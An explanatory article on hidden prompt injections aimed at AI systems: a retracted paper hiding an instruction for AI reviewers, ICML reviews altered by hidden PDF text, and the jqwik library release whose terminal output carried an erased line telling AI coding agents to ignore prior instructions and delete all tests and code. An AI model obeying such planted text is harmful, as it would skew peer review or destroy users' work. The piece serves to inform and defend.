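In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* after its authors confirmed inserting a hidden instruction for an AI reviewer, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University who looks for problems in published research, found the instruction by searching the preprint for the word "Ignore". The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph it was hidden in. Retraction Watch's *'Give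 this paper a good review'* (2026) says the prompt appeared in the published paper, but quotes Brown as saying the text box is missing from the journal's version. The prompt may have been in the reviewers' copy, and someone may have removed it before publication.

There is no public evidence that a hidden prompt got any of these papers a better review. Tomorrow's Publisher refers to experiments in which such prompts raised scores, but in practice a prompt works only if a reviewer uploads the paper and trusts the answer. The ICML results show that such reviewers exist, since nearly 1,800 reviews under both rules together contained text that a model had added because of a hidden instruction in a PDF. An author's instruction in the same files would have reached the same models. The models might have been less likely to change a verdict than to add two phrases, so the number of reviews an author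 could have swayed is unknown.

### Mitchell Hashimoto's traps and the jqwik library

Open-source maintainers face a similar problem when strangers send them AI-written code. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, has set traps for contributors who submit such code without reading it. Contributors who read their own pull requests have a good chance of finding and deleting planted text. If conspicuous text remains, the maintainer has better evidence of unread work than ICML had, because ICML's phrases were meant to blend in.

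On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing library jqwik, released version 1.10.0, which printed a line telling AI agents to disregard their earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that the library then printed control characters that erased the line from a terminal screen. A person watching the tests run saw nothing unusual, but a program that captured the output, such as a build service or a coding agent, received the full line.

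The library's own maintainer added the line to jqwik, whereas an outsider used a stolen token to add the destructive prompt to Amazon Q. Checking who published the jqwik release would therefore not have revealed a problem. Developers who accepted the new version could have stopped the line only by inspecting the library itself, because such an update normally appears to them as a changed version number.

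Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line in his build logs on 27 May, after an automated tool had updated the library. He took the package apart, found the code responsible and reported it publicly. Batllet did not object to resisting AI agents, but pointed out that the person harmed would be the one whose work an agent deleted. Claude recognised the instruction and ignored it in his case, according to Jacobs in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*.

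Link later explained the behaviour in jqwik's documentation and release notes. Snyk reports that the release notes did not mention it on 25 May, so anyone who reads the current notes may wrongly conclude that users were warned. Link told Jacobs that he was receiving threats and would not comment further before consulting a lawyer. In earlier writing, he had criticised generative AI for its energy use and spreading misinformation.

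There are no known losses. Jacobs's headline says the trick "almost worked", but the one agent whose response she describes refused to follow it. HD Moore, the head of the security company runZero, said the line "likely" also deleted tests that users had written, but this seems to be his judgement of what an obedient agent would do. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* claims that agents obeyed and deleted tests. No first-hand report from an affected developer supports this, and Batllet's account contradicts it for Claude.

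Link's line was not a planted test like ICML's, because it would not have let him identify who had failed to read their agent's output. It also does not fit the usual definition of an attack in the wild, since Link had the right to publish a new version. But he did not have users' permission to delete their work, and a less resistant agent could have deleted it before anyone saw the instruction.
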